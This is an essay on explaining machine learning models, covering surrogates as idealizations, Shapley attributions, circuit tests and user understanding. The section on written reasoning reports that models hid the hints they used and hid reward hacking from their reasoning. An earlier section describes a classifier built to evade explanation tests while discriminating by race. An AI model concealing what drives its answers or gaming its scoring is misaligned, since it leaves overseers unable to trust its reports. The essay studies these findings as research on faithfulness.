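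Superseded theories are a different case. Copernicus thought the Earth moved around the sun in a circle, and Kepler corrected this to an ellipse. Later astronomers gave up absolute space, so they can no longer say simply that the Earth goes around the sun. Elgin thinks each step improved people's understanding of the planets, though the central claim was false each time. Similarly, a child who believes that humans descended from apes understands something about evolution, although the common ancestor of humans and the other great apes was not, strictly speaking, an ape.

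Michael Strevens offers a simpler account, on which idealizations do no harm because they misrepresent only factors that make no difference to what scientists want to explain. Real gas molecules aren't spheres, for example, but their exact shape doesn't affect how pressure varies with volume. Ross (2021), in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, points out that this account can't explain the child's progress, because the child's explanation depends entirely on descent from apes.

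Elgin doesn't recommend believing these falsehoods. In *Replies*, Elgin (2020) stresses that people should know whether they are accepting a claim as true or as a felicitous falsehood. One reason is that felicitous falsehoods don't combine the way truths do. Physicists can treat an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for one purpose and as a rigid shell for another, but treating it as both at once isn't useful. A bank with two surrogates of its loan model, each fitted for a different purpose, could easily have the same problem if it combined them.

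### Central mistakes and recovered truths

In *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, Carter and Gordon (2016) raise two objections to views they attribute to Zagzebski and Elgin. If truth didn't matter at all, a coherent delusion would count as understanding. It would also be puzzling that people stop saying someone understands quantum mechanics when they learn that the person's textbooks were shams. These objections are weaker against Elgin, who requires an account as a whole to answer to the facts.

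Carter and Gordon prefer Jonathan Kvanvig's view that someone can understand a subject despite having false beliefs about peripheral matters, but not about central ones. On this view, the zoologist understands bats, but Copernicus did not understand the planets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it isn't clear what makes a belief central, and that a single central mistake would keep someone from understanding a subject even if they were right about everything else.

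What is central probably depends on the question. In the loan model, the postcode affects the decision only for applicants with a stable income and no guarantor. A manager who forecasts next month's approvals might treat it as peripheral, but it is central for an applicant refused because of her address. Daniel Wilkenfeld has proposed something similar, that practical concerns determine which beliefs count as central.

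People can also understand a theory they know to be false. Carter and Gordon say that a student of Ptolemy's astronomy does this by holding the true belief that, *according to Ptolemy*, the sun goes around the Earth. They add that a student who believed the theory itself would not understand it. This seems to imply that Ptolemy didn't understand his own theory, which is hard to accept. But the same qualification could be useful to a loan officer, who could think "according to the surrogate, this applicant will be approved". She would then hold no false belief about the loan model, though so far she would understand only the surrogate.

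Ross, who takes a stricter view than Kvanvig, argues that a person's understanding consists entirely of true beliefs, but that false beliefs can still be useful because they lead people to true ones. Suppose a man from Espoo tells a bartender in London that he comes from Helsinki, the much better-known city next door. The bartender now has one false belief and several true ones, for instance that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters. If the man had said "Espoo", the bartender might have learned less. Similarly, the child who hears that humans descended from apes may conclude that humans have non-human ancestors and developed through gradual change.

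Ross has two arguments that these truths do all the work:

- Suppose two children both believe that humans descended from apes, but one thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks it happened overnight. The first understands evolution better. They share the false belief, so the difference must come from the true one.
- Now suppose two children already believe all the nearby truths, and only one is told that humans descended from apes. If she learns nothing else that is true, it is hard to see how her understanding has improved.

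Rancourt's main case suggests instead that someone with less accurate beliefs can understand something better. Two students are equally good at mathematics. One has learned Einstein's general relativity, which we can suppose is exactly true, and the other believes that Newton's laws are exactly true. When they try to work out how the planets move, the first student can't solve Einstein's equations. The second derives orbits that are nearly right and can answer many new questions about them, so she seems to understand the planets' motion better.

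One could reply that she relies on a true belief, that Newton's laws are accurate enough for planets. But she may never have formed that belief, and her calculations start from the laws themselves. Ross suggests instead that a person who could infer new truths from a falsehood has only the capacity to understand until they infer them. This makes understanding begin strangely late, since a student who has mastered mechanics over the summer already understands it before the examination begins. If grasping an account means being able to use it, Rancourt seems right that a false belief can increase understanding.

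He also argues that a true belief can reduce understanding. Someone who knows the basic facts about President Kennedy's assassination learns that Kennedy's brain went missing in the 1960s. There is strong evidence that his brother took it so that it could be buried. Without that context, the fact suggests a conspiracy and makes the person worse at answering questions about the assassination. Telling a loan officer only that the model uses postcodes could have a similar effect, if she then suspected that the address caused every refusal.

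Rancourt ranks five states from best to worst, assuming equal mental abilities. Each has a counterpart for someone who wants to understand a large network.

| State | Counterpart for a network |
|---|---|
| True beliefs the person can use | A correct account simple enough to reason with |
| True beliefs too hard to use, plus useful falsehoods known to be false | The full list of parameters and a surrogate labelled as approximate |
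| Useful falsehoods believed to be true | A surrogate mistaken for the network's own rule |
| True beliefs the person can't use | The list of parameters alone |
| Useless falsehoods | A surrogate that rarely matches the network |

The philosophers disagree more about the third and fourth rows than about the second. Elgin also wants people to know which of their premises are false, and Ross could say the person in the second row has true beliefs about where the surrogate works.

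Potochnik observes in *Abandoning Veritism* that both sides now accept that idealizations help scientists and that explanations must meet some standard of accuracy. She distinguishes a false assumption from the model it makes possible. The assumption that molecules are points need not be even roughly true, but the resulting law should approximate how gases behave. Biologists explain cooperation, such as that among bacteria, by assuming that successful strategies spread in proportion to their success. They know that inheritance is more complicated and have more accurate genetic models, but these can hide the pattern that cooperation benefits everyone involved. Potochnik thinks philosophers who insist on truth have trouble explaining why scientists keep the simpler account. Ross could answer that it is an easy way to learn some truths. Either way, someone rating an explanation should ask separately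 what it falsely assumes and how accurate its results are.

### Surrogates as idealizations

In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin objects that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere. She adds that if a surrogate agrees with the original model 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, so nobody can trust either the explanations or the model.

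A surrogate can also match the original's outputs while using different inputs. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may be related to race only through age and criminal history. Because these factors are correlated with race, a surrogate that used race could still agree with COMPAS about most real defendants. They would disagree if a defendant's race were changed but age and record stayed the same.

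She recommends instead using models simple enough to read, which is good advice where such a model performs equally well. But her argument that explanations must be wrong applies only to surrogates that cover every input. The explanation "The model refuses anyone without a stable income" is true of the loan model and doesn't make the model redundant.

The philosopher Will Fleisher defends false explanations more directly in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI* (2022). He considers the objection that post-hoc methods only rationalize a model's decisions, because the system that produces the explanation works quite differently from the model. He answers that we should treat such explanations as idealized scientific models. Physicists, for example, learn about real gases from a model that treats molecules as points, even though real gases work differently.

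This defeats the objection in principle, but it doesn't show that any particular surrogate is a good idealization. Physicists choose to ignore molecular attraction, and they know roughly at what pressures this stops working. What a surrogate omits depends on a fitting procedure, and the user may not know when the omissions matter.

Emily Sullivan takes up this problem in her 2024 paper *SIDEs* (separating idealizations from deceptive explanations). She agrees with Fleisher that falsehood alone is no reason to reject an explanation. She judges an explanation by its purpose, the distortions its method introduces, and whether those distortions can serve that purpose or mislead. She concludes that counterfactual explanations and the leading methods for scoring feature importance often fail as idealizations, and suggests ways to improve them.

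An explanation can fit the facts closely enough for one purpose but not for another. Suppose a lender's model uses postcodes, and a rejected applicant is told only "You would have got the loan with a guarantor." Leaving out the postcode does little harm to an applicant who can find a guarantor, but it would mislead a regulator checking for discrimination by address.

Elgin's discussion of economics also suggests that a theory can fit an overall pattern without explaining individual cases. No car buyer is the perfectly rational agent of economic theory, but individual quirks can cancel out, so the theory may predict total sales quite well. It can't explain why a particular customer chose a red Audi. Likewise, a surrogate might explain a lender's overall approval rate but be no use to an applicant whose result it gets wrong.

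### What an agreement rate can miss

The simplest measure of faithfulness is the share of inputs on which the explanation and the model give the same output. If *h* is the model, *g* the surrogate and *D* the distribution from which the inputs come, then:

agreement = probability that *g*(*x*) = *h*(*x*), for *x* drawn from *D*

Like coverage, the result depends heavily on *D*. The loan surrogate's 87.5 per cent assumes that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common. If four in ten real applicants have a stable income but neither of the other advantages, agreement falls to 60 per cent. If there are no such applicants, it rises to 100 per cent, although the rule is still false. It also matters whether the surrogate's disagreements with the model are spread thinly over all applicants or all fall on one group.

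Researchers often test explanations on artificial inputs, which can hide the model's behaviour on real ones. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues showed this for two popular feature attribution methods. Both methods rely on altered inputs, which can have combinations of features that no real person has. The researchers built a classifier that discriminated by race when it received real people's data but switched to a harmless rule when it detected an altered input. The attributions mostly pointed to the harmless features.

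Even perfect agreement between an explanation and a model's outputs does not show how the model works. In *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, Räz (2024) distinguishes the function a model computes from the model itself. An agreement rate measures only how well an explanation fits the function, so it could not have distinguished the networks that used different methods to add numbers on a clock.

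### Changing the network

Researchers test a claim about a network's computation by changing the network itself, as they did with the clock networks. They can replace internal values with zeros, with averages, or with the values from another input. For a circuit, they may replace all the values outside it to see whether the behaviour remains, and all the values inside it to see whether the behaviour disappears.

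These tests are more informative than an agreement rate, but they can mislead. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found components that copy the name "Mary" to the output. When they switched these off, other components partly compensated. Performance may therefore drop only slightly when researchers switch off a component, even if the model normally uses it.

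The choice of replacement values also matters, because some of them put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders reported in 2024 that the measured faithfulness of published circuits varied greatly with seemingly minor details of this kind. A circuit's faithfulness score is hard to interpret without the replacement method.

The best-known experiment of this type tested heat maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses what it has learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working backwards. Some methods passed, including Grad-CAM and the plain gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel.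 Two others, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, produced nearly the same map after the researchers randomized the upper layers. Their maps still traced the outline of a bird in the photograph, much as simple edge-detection software would.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 8. Networks trained on these labels memorized them, reaching over 95 per cent accuracy on the training images, but did no better than chance on new ones. Some methods still produced maps much like those for a properly trained network. A viewer who found such a map convincing would have been responding to the image itself rather than to anything the network had learned about digits.

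A map can pass these checks without being faithful. In 2023, Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that uninformative maps resembling random noise can easily pass the first test, because they change when the parameters change. They also argued that a faithful map need not change completely, because strong signals from the unchanged lower layers tend to survive. The checks are therefore more useful for identifying some bad methods than for ranking the others.

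Another problem with circuits is that several may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained networks on simple logical functions, such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks were small enough for the researchers to check every candidate explanation. For a single network, they found dozens of circuits that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and many ways to interpret each circuit. They also started from possible algorithms and looked for places where the network might carry them out, and found that different algorithms passed the causal tests for the same network.

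Some of these circuits may overlap or reflect spare capacity in the network. But if two explanations describe different algorithms, they can't both be the only correct description of how the network works. The researchers consider either accepting any explanation that lets people predict and control the network or demanding stricter tests. The first response fits Elgin's remarks about the nucleus, as long as nobody treats the chosen circuit as the only one. Ross would presumably credit someone who learned one of these circuits only with the truths they could recover from it, such as that this part of the network is enough to compute XOR. It isn't known how far the result applies to large networks, where nobody can check every candidate.

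### Reasoning that a model writes out

Language models that write out their reasoning before answering seem to explain their answers with no extra work. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often this reasoning mentions something that demonstrably influenced the answer.

Researchers gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a Stanford professor favoured the answer and a note hidden in the question's formatting. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. Both models acknowledged hints less often on harder questions.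 The reasoning that omitted the hint was usually longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do this on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings the exploit appeared in its reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time.

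The design is good because only the hint changed between the two questions, so the hint very probably caused most of the switches. Reasoning that leaves out the hint doesn't explain why the model gave that answer, even if every step is valid. The steps may still be useful to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is correct.

The percentages may not hold for all written reasoning. Both models date from early 2025, and they could use a hint without working anything out. When a task is too hard to do without intermediate steps, a model may have to do part of the computation in its written reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more informative in such cases. Even then, it could leave out whatever influenced the model's choice of steps.

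### A test for a false explanation

Strevens's idea about factors that make no difference can be turned into a practical test with three steps:

1. Name the falsehood. State what the explanation claims or implies that isn't true of the model.
2. Say what it leaves out or distorts.
3. Check that this makes no difference to the question asked, at the precision the person needs.

The loan surrogate leaves out the guarantor and the postcode, and wrongly predicts that everyone with a stable income gets a loan. Suppose a manager wants to forecast next month's approvals to within five percentage points, and 2 per cent of applicants have a stable income but neither a guarantor nor a favourable postcode. The surrogate will overestimate approvals by two percentage points, which is accurate enough for the forecast. But it can't explain to one of those applicants why the model refused her, because it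 predicts that she would get the loan.

The language model's story about carrying the one is false because it leaves out the two parallel calculations. A pupil who wants to check the sum can still follow the schoolbook method, but a researcher who wants to predict which sums the model will get wrong needs to know about the parallel calculations, since an error in its estimate of the sum's size could leave the last digit correct.

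The third step is often easy, because the assessor can vary what the explanation leaves out and run the model again. The first step can be harder. Before the researchers planted their hints, a reader of the written reasoning could not tell what was missing from it. If nobody can yet name the falsehood in an explanation, the explanation is best described as "untested", even if it has matched the model on every input so far.

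## Whether the explanation gives each factor its proper weight

Two loan officers have studied the full table of the loan model and agree on every line. When a refused applicant asks what went wrong, one officer looks at her income first. The other always starts with her postcode, because he once read a newspaper story about lenders and addresses. He never says anything false, but four of the five kinds of refused applicant lack a stable income, and a different address would not help any of those four.

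On the account drawn from Elgin, the officer who looks at income first understands the model better because that officer weights the factors more appropriately. An explanation that mentions the postcode first and at length can lead its reader to give the postcode too much weight, even if every statement in the explanation is true. Weighting matters especially for feature attributions, which consist only of weights.

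### What makes a weight correct

One answer is that a factor deserves weight to the extent that it makes a difference in the system itself, regardless of who is asking. Michael Strevens has the best-known procedure for finding difference-makers. He starts with a description of the causes that guarantees the event, then removes everything that can be removed without losing the guarantee. A factor made a difference if it appears in at least one of the minimal descriptions this can produce.

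For an applicant with all three advantages, there are two minimal descriptions, "stable income and guarantor" and "stable income and favoured postcode". All three features therefore made a difference, and income seems the most important because it appears in both descriptions. But the procedure sorts factors into those that mattered and those that didn't, and doesn't by itself show how much each one mattered.

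Another answer is that a factor's importance depends on the question. Räz's example is the question of why Adam ate the apple. If the stress falls on "Adam", a good answer might be that nobody else was there. If it falls on "apple", a good answer might be that there was also pie but Adam was watching his diet. Each question contrasts the same event with a different alternative, so a different part of the event's history matters. Similarly, someone refused a loan may want to know what separates refusals from approvals in general, or only which small change would have got her approved.

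Weighting factors by the difference they make prevents a lender from making the postcode look unimportant by choosing a convenient question. The second answer, that weight depends on the question, explains why sensible people weight the same facts differently. Räz thinks explanations should depend on context to some extent but not be purely subjective, and the two answers can be combined to fit that view. The person asking chooses the contrast, and the model then determines how much difference each factor makes to it. A weight can be wrong because it misstates that difference or because it belongs to a contrast nobody asked about.

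### Dividing one approval among three features

The most popular way to measure such differences comes from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley asked how a group of players should divide what they earn together when some contribute more than others. To apply his answer to a model, we treat the features as players and the output as the earnings. We also need a baseline, an input or set of inputs to compare with.

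Let *N* be the set of *n* features, and let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when the features in *S* have the applicant's values and all others have the baseline's. The Shapley value of feature *i* is:

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that doesn't include *i*. The last bracket is the change in output when feature *i* switches from the baseline's value to the applicant's. The fraction is the share of all switching orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. So the Shapley value is the average change a feature causes when the features switch one at a time in a random order.

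We can compare the applicant who has all three advantages with someone who has none, scoring approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The three advantages can be added one at a time in six different orders, and in each order a single addition changes the refusal to an approval.

| Order of switching | Switch that brings approval |
|---|---|
| income, guarantor, postcode | guarantor |
| income, postcode, guarantor | postcode |
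| guarantor, income, postcode | income |
| guarantor, postcode, income | income |
| postcode, income, guarantor | income |
| postcode, guarantor, income | income |

Adding income produces the approval in four of the six orders, and adding the guarantor or the postcode does so in one each. The Shapley values of income, the guarantor and the postcode are therefore 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

Other reasonable calculations for the same applicant give very different numbers.

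| Calculation | Income | Guarantor | Postcode | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, compared with someone who has no advantages | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How much did each feature add, averaged over all orders? |
| Remove one feature at a time | 1 | 0 | 0 | Which single loss would cost her the loan? |
| Shapley, compared with someone who has only a stable income | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Why did she get the loan when that person didn't? |
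| Shapley, compared with the average of all eight kinds of applicant | 11/24 | 1/12 | 1/12 | What put her above the average applicant? |

None of these rows contains an error. Income gets zero in the third row because both people have a stable income, so it can't explain why the model treated them differently. But she would lose the loan if she lost her income, so anyone who read that zero as "income doesn't matter" would badly misunderstand the model.

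The second row is the most misleading for an auditor who wants to know whether the lender uses addresses. Removing either the postcode or the guarantor changes nothing, because the other is still enough for approval. Spare components in GPT-2 small similarly hid the effect of switching off the components that copy names. If most approved applicants had both advantages, the auditor could test hundreds of them by removing one factor at a time and rarely see the postcode change a decision.

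The auditor needs to check directly whether changing only the postcode ever changes a decision, as it does for applicants with a stable income and no guarantor. When such an applicant gets the loan because of her postcode, her Shapley values relative to an applicant with no advantages are 1/2 for income and 1/2 for postcode. The postcode's weight is three times as large as for the applicant with all three advantages, so a feature's weight for one person is a poor guide to its importance in the model.

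Shapley proved that his division is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never changes anything gets nothing, and the shares from two games add up when the games are combined. These conditions are attractive for dividing money, but it is less clear that they define importance. The guarantor and the postcode get equal values because they are interchangeable in the model's rule, but they aren't interchangeable for a regulator if the law lets lenders consider only one of them.

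### What practitioners do when methods disagree

Data scientists rarely work with models small enough to check by hand, and they often run several attribution methods on the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal under one method and against it under another. Almost all thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different methods. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each pushed the prediction up or down.

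The researchers then measured disagreement between six methods:

- LIME fits a simple linear model to the complex model's outputs for inputs close to the one in question.
- KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. It is one version of SHAP, a family of methods that usually take the training data as the baseline.
- Gradient is the plain gradient, the output's sensitivity to each feature.
- SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input.
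- Gradient × Input multiplies the gradient by the feature's value.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input, and multiplies the result by the distance the feature travels.

On a network that predicted the risk ratings of the COMPAS tool from seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The disagreement was worse on a network that sorted news articles by topic, where for most pairs, fewer than one in ten of the 11 highest-scoring words had the same rank under both methods. For photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. But the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, was 0.001.

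Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so different methods may go wrong in different ways. In their results for the COMPAS data, Gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input with Integrated Gradients, but neither method in one pair agreed with either method in the other. One would also expect this pattern if the two pairs measured different things.

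This can happen even in a model with no hidden workings. Suppose a credit score is twice the applicant's savings, in thousands of pounds, plus her years in her job. The gradient is 2 for savings and 1 for years, so savings matter more if the question is what a small increase would do. But an applicant with £1,000 and ten years in her job gets 2 points from savings and 10 from years. Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero therefore put years first, which is also correct because they measure how many points each factor contributes to her score.

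Disagreement between methods would do little harm if practitioners chose methods by the question they wanted to answer. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network to 25 people from universities and companies, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. They picked KernelSHAP in 67 per cent of the disagreements involving it, and Gradient × Input in only 7 per cent. In a third of cases they cited general merits of the method, such as its theory or how recently it was published. In another third they chose the explanation that better matched their intuition, which makes an explanation much less useful.

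Fourteen of the participants had encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way of resolving them, and two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness to the model. The sample is small, but none of the 14 is reported to have started by asking what each method measures.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead proposes training the model so that attribution methods agree more about it, with a setting that controls how much. This may be worthwhile if it makes models easier to explain. But agreement is useful evidence mainly when the model wasn't trained to produce it, and methods that measure different things should sometimes give different results.

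### A theorem about reading the scores

Choosing a respected method doesn't solve the problem either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods can fail completely at questions people often use them to answer. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores for an input *x* add up to the difference between the model's output for *x* and its average output over the baseline: Σ φ*ⱼ* = *f*(*x*) − average of *f*.
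- **Linearity.** If a model simply adds together separate functions of each feature, a feature's score is what it would be if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The questions concern what would happen to the output if one feature changed slightly. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would raise her chances, and a hospital may want to know whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis.

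Suppose two lenders' models score applicants by savings alone. Both give 0.3 to the baseline, someone with no savings, and 0.5 to an applicant with £10,000. By completeness, her savings get an attribution of +0.2 in both cases. In one model the score rises steadily with savings. In the other it peaks at £5,000 and then falls, so saving a little more would lower her score. Nobody could tell from the +0.2 which model scored her.

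The proof generalises this. For any model, one can build another that behaves identically near the applicant but differently further away, where some of the baseline lies. Adjusting its behaviour there can give the feature any score. So there are always models that behave in opposite ways near the applicant but for which the feature gets the same score.

To state the result, Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who must decide between two hypotheses, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls", by any rule that looks only at the scores. Specificity is the rule's guaranteed chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, and sensitivity is its guaranteed chance when the second is true. The theorem says that:

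specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule is guaranteed to recognise falling models at least 80 per cent of the time, the highest rate that can be guaranteed for rising ones is therefore 20 per cent. Someone who ignored the scores and guessed "falling" with a probability of 80 per cent would do just as well.

The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary continuously around its present value and some of the baseline lies outside the range in question. The second is that the possible models are flexible enough to behave one way near the input and another way elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible. The usual methods correctly describe linear models, which aren't.

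The theorem doesn't apply to the loan model because the model has only yes-or-no features. This limit may also affect one of the paper's own examples, in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues used Shapley values to study the rules that decide who may join a cancer trial. They took a value near zero to mean that a rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, which compares death rates between patients who get a treatment and those who don't. Bilodeau and colleagues object that this conclusion may be no more reliable than guessing. But a trial either uses a rule or doesn't, so it isn't clear that the theorem covers this case.

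A Shapley value of zero can still mislead with yes-or-no features. Suppose XOR, from the circuit experiments, has two true inputs and is compared with a baseline where both are false. Whichever input switches first changes the output from 0 to 1, and the other changes it back to 0. Averaged over the two orders, each input's gains and losses cancel, so both Shapley values are zero, even though changing either input alone would change the output. A trial rule that helped in some combinations and harmed in others could get a zero in the same way.

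### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee in the theorem has to hold for every model the user might face, including ones nobody would train, so the theorem doesn't rule out that the scores are informative about the networks people actually use. It also doesn't cover someone who combines the scores with other knowledge of the model, or the plain gradient, which is neither complete nor affected by distant baselines. The gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature.

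Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, using five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wine origins, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and, for 20 examples per network, checked whether the scores showed which way to move a feature and whether the output depended on it. To find the right answers, they moved the feature by up to a tenth of its range in each direction and reran the network.

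SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are weaker evidence because the researchers treated every pixel as a separate feature, and few people need to know what happens when a single pixel changes. The tabular results are more worrying because credit data is where lenders would want to use SHAP.

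A complete and linear score can mislead even for very simple functions of one variable, of the form *axⁿ* − *x* with *a* chosen at random. Under certain conditions on the baseline, its sign gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. For these functions the sign is therefore better than a coin toss, but it is wrong too often for most applicants to want to rely on it when planning their finances.

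Defenders of attribution scores can reply that critics fault the scores for failing to measure something they were never meant to measure. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly argued in 2020 that a Shapley value is a contrastive explanation, which compares an input with a chosen set of reference inputs and is easy to misread if that set isn't stated. The +0.2 for savings correctly measures how far the applicant's savings put her above someone with none, and it is the same for both lenders because that difference is the same. It doesn't measure the effect of the next pound she saves, and a user who knew the baseline and the question would not expect it to.

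This reply seems right, and it is compatible with the theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should first define what they want to know. But the reply works better for one feature than for several. When features interact, a Shapley value is an average over orders of adding them, and nobody actually acquired the features in those orders. No change to the approved applicant's circumstances would alter the model's output by 2/3. The number may still help users decide which features to examine first, but it is hard to say what decision would depend on its being 2/3 rather than 11/24.

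Once the question is clear, running the model is often a better way to answer it. For the loan model, eight runs answer it completely. In a larger example, Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a watermark appears, and a network whose output can't change faster than its inputs. About 20,000 runs are enough to test whether a 5 per cent change in the pixels can move the output by more than 1 per cent. The test detects such an effect more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. This takes little compute for a small network, but the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing a long document word by word would be infeasible.

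### Weights in large models

The same growth affects Shapley values, because an exact calculation requires the model's output for every subset of the features. This is infeasible for a prompt of thousands of words, so researchers have to approximate, and the approximation determines which kinds of importance they can detect.

Most methods give each word a separate score, which hides the effects words have in combination. *SPEX* (Justin Singh Kang, Landon Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that scores combinations of features. It handles inputs of about a thousand features by assuming that only a few combinations matter. On long inputs, its scores reproduced the outputs of language models up to 20 per cent more faithfully than methods that score features individually.

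The loan model shows why combinations help. With 1 for yes and 0 for no, its whole rule is:

output = income × guarantor + income × postcode − income × guarantor × postcode

The last term stops the model from counting an applicant with all three advantages twice. Splitting each term equally among its features gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3 for income and 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 for each of the others, which are the Shapley values again. A reader can rebuild the full table from the three combinations but not from the three Shapley values, because a model that added 2/3 of a point for income and 1/6 for each of the others would have the same values. In that model, losing the postcode advantage would always lower the score.

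Another common shortcut is to look at a language model's attention scores, but simple averages of them don't reliably measure how much each part of the input matters. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025), Benjamin Cohen-Wang, Yung-Sung Chuang and Aleksander Madry instead learned how to combine the scores, using the measured effects of removing parts of the input. Their method did about as well as approaches that need many removals, with much less computation.

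They also used the scores to delete less important passages from the material a model was given, and the model's answers to questions improved. This is good evidence that the scores are useful. It also suggests that the deleted passages had some influence, since removing material with no effect could not have improved the answers. Passages that each deserve little weight may still deserve considerable weight together.

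Anthropic's researchers make a similar judgement in their papers on circuit tracing, where they leave the weakest influences out of the graphs. A feature left out of the graph for one prompt may be central in the graph for another, so its absence doesn't show that it is unimportant in the model.

A factor's correct weight in a model may differ from its weight in the world, as with the laterality marker in the X-ray networks. Oh and Jin list recent uses of attribution and similar methods, in fields from neuroscience to economics, by researchers who wanted to learn about their subject and not just about a network. They point out that a careful scientist wouldn't publish a feature's high score as proof that the feature produces the phenomenon. She would read what others have found about the feature, compare the network's reliance on it with what is known about similar systems, and run an experiment.

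## Testing whether a person has grasped the explanation

A person can read an explanation that covers most of a model, connects its parts, fits the facts and weights every factor properly, and still not understand the model. Buschmeier and colleagues point out that even a good explanation may produce no understanding at all. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* suggests that this is because readers have to do their own work to construct understanding from an explanation. Suppose two loan officers read that a model approves applicants who have a stable income and either a guarantor or a favoured postcode. One memorises the sentence. The other works out that among applicants with a stable income, losing a favoured postcode hurts only those without a guarantor. The second officer understands the model better.

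### From restating to applying

Baumberger starts from exams, because scientists use them to find out whether a student has grasped a theory. A student with a minimal grasp can follow someone else's application of the theory, put it in her own words and summarise how the theory works, perhaps with a diagram. A student with a good grasp can apply the theory to new cases without help.

Like de Regt, Baumberger looks for rough predictions made without calculation, because students can often get the right number without understanding the method. He cites the philosopher Mark Newman's observation that most novices who solve quantitative problems almost as well as their teachers fail on qualitative ones. A good grasp may also include knowing where the theory stops applying, especially if the theory is an idealisation.

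It is easy to write test questions for these abilities. Suppose a loan officer receives the surrogate "approve anyone with a stable income and refuse everyone else", with a note that the model also refuses people with a stable income if they have neither a guarantor nor a favoured postcode.

| Task | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Restate the explanation | How do the rule and the note fit together? | The rule works unless a stable income is the applicant's only advantage |
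| Predict an output | An applicant has a stable income and a guarantor but no favoured postcode. What will the model do? | Approve |
| Predict the effect of a change | Her guarantor withdraws. What now? | Refuse |
| Spot a failure | Which of these four applicants does the short rule get wrong? | The one whose only advantage is a stable income |
| Say where it stops applying | The lender retrains the model on new data. Can you still use the rule? | Not without checking it against the new model |

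An officer who remembers the rule but has forgotten the note will predict the first applicant's result correctly but get the next question wrong. She could therefore get full marks on a test made up only of ordinary predictions.

### What people learn from explanations

Researchers began running careful tests of this kind in the late 2010s. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predicted prices. The experiments varied only how the model was presented, with either two features or eight and with its formula either shown or hidden.

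In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, unsurprisingly, since they could work it out from the formula on the screen. Those who saw the eight-feature formula were worst. People also did not follow the simple, visible model any more closely than the complex, hidden one, although on ordinary apartments they would have done better to copy the model.

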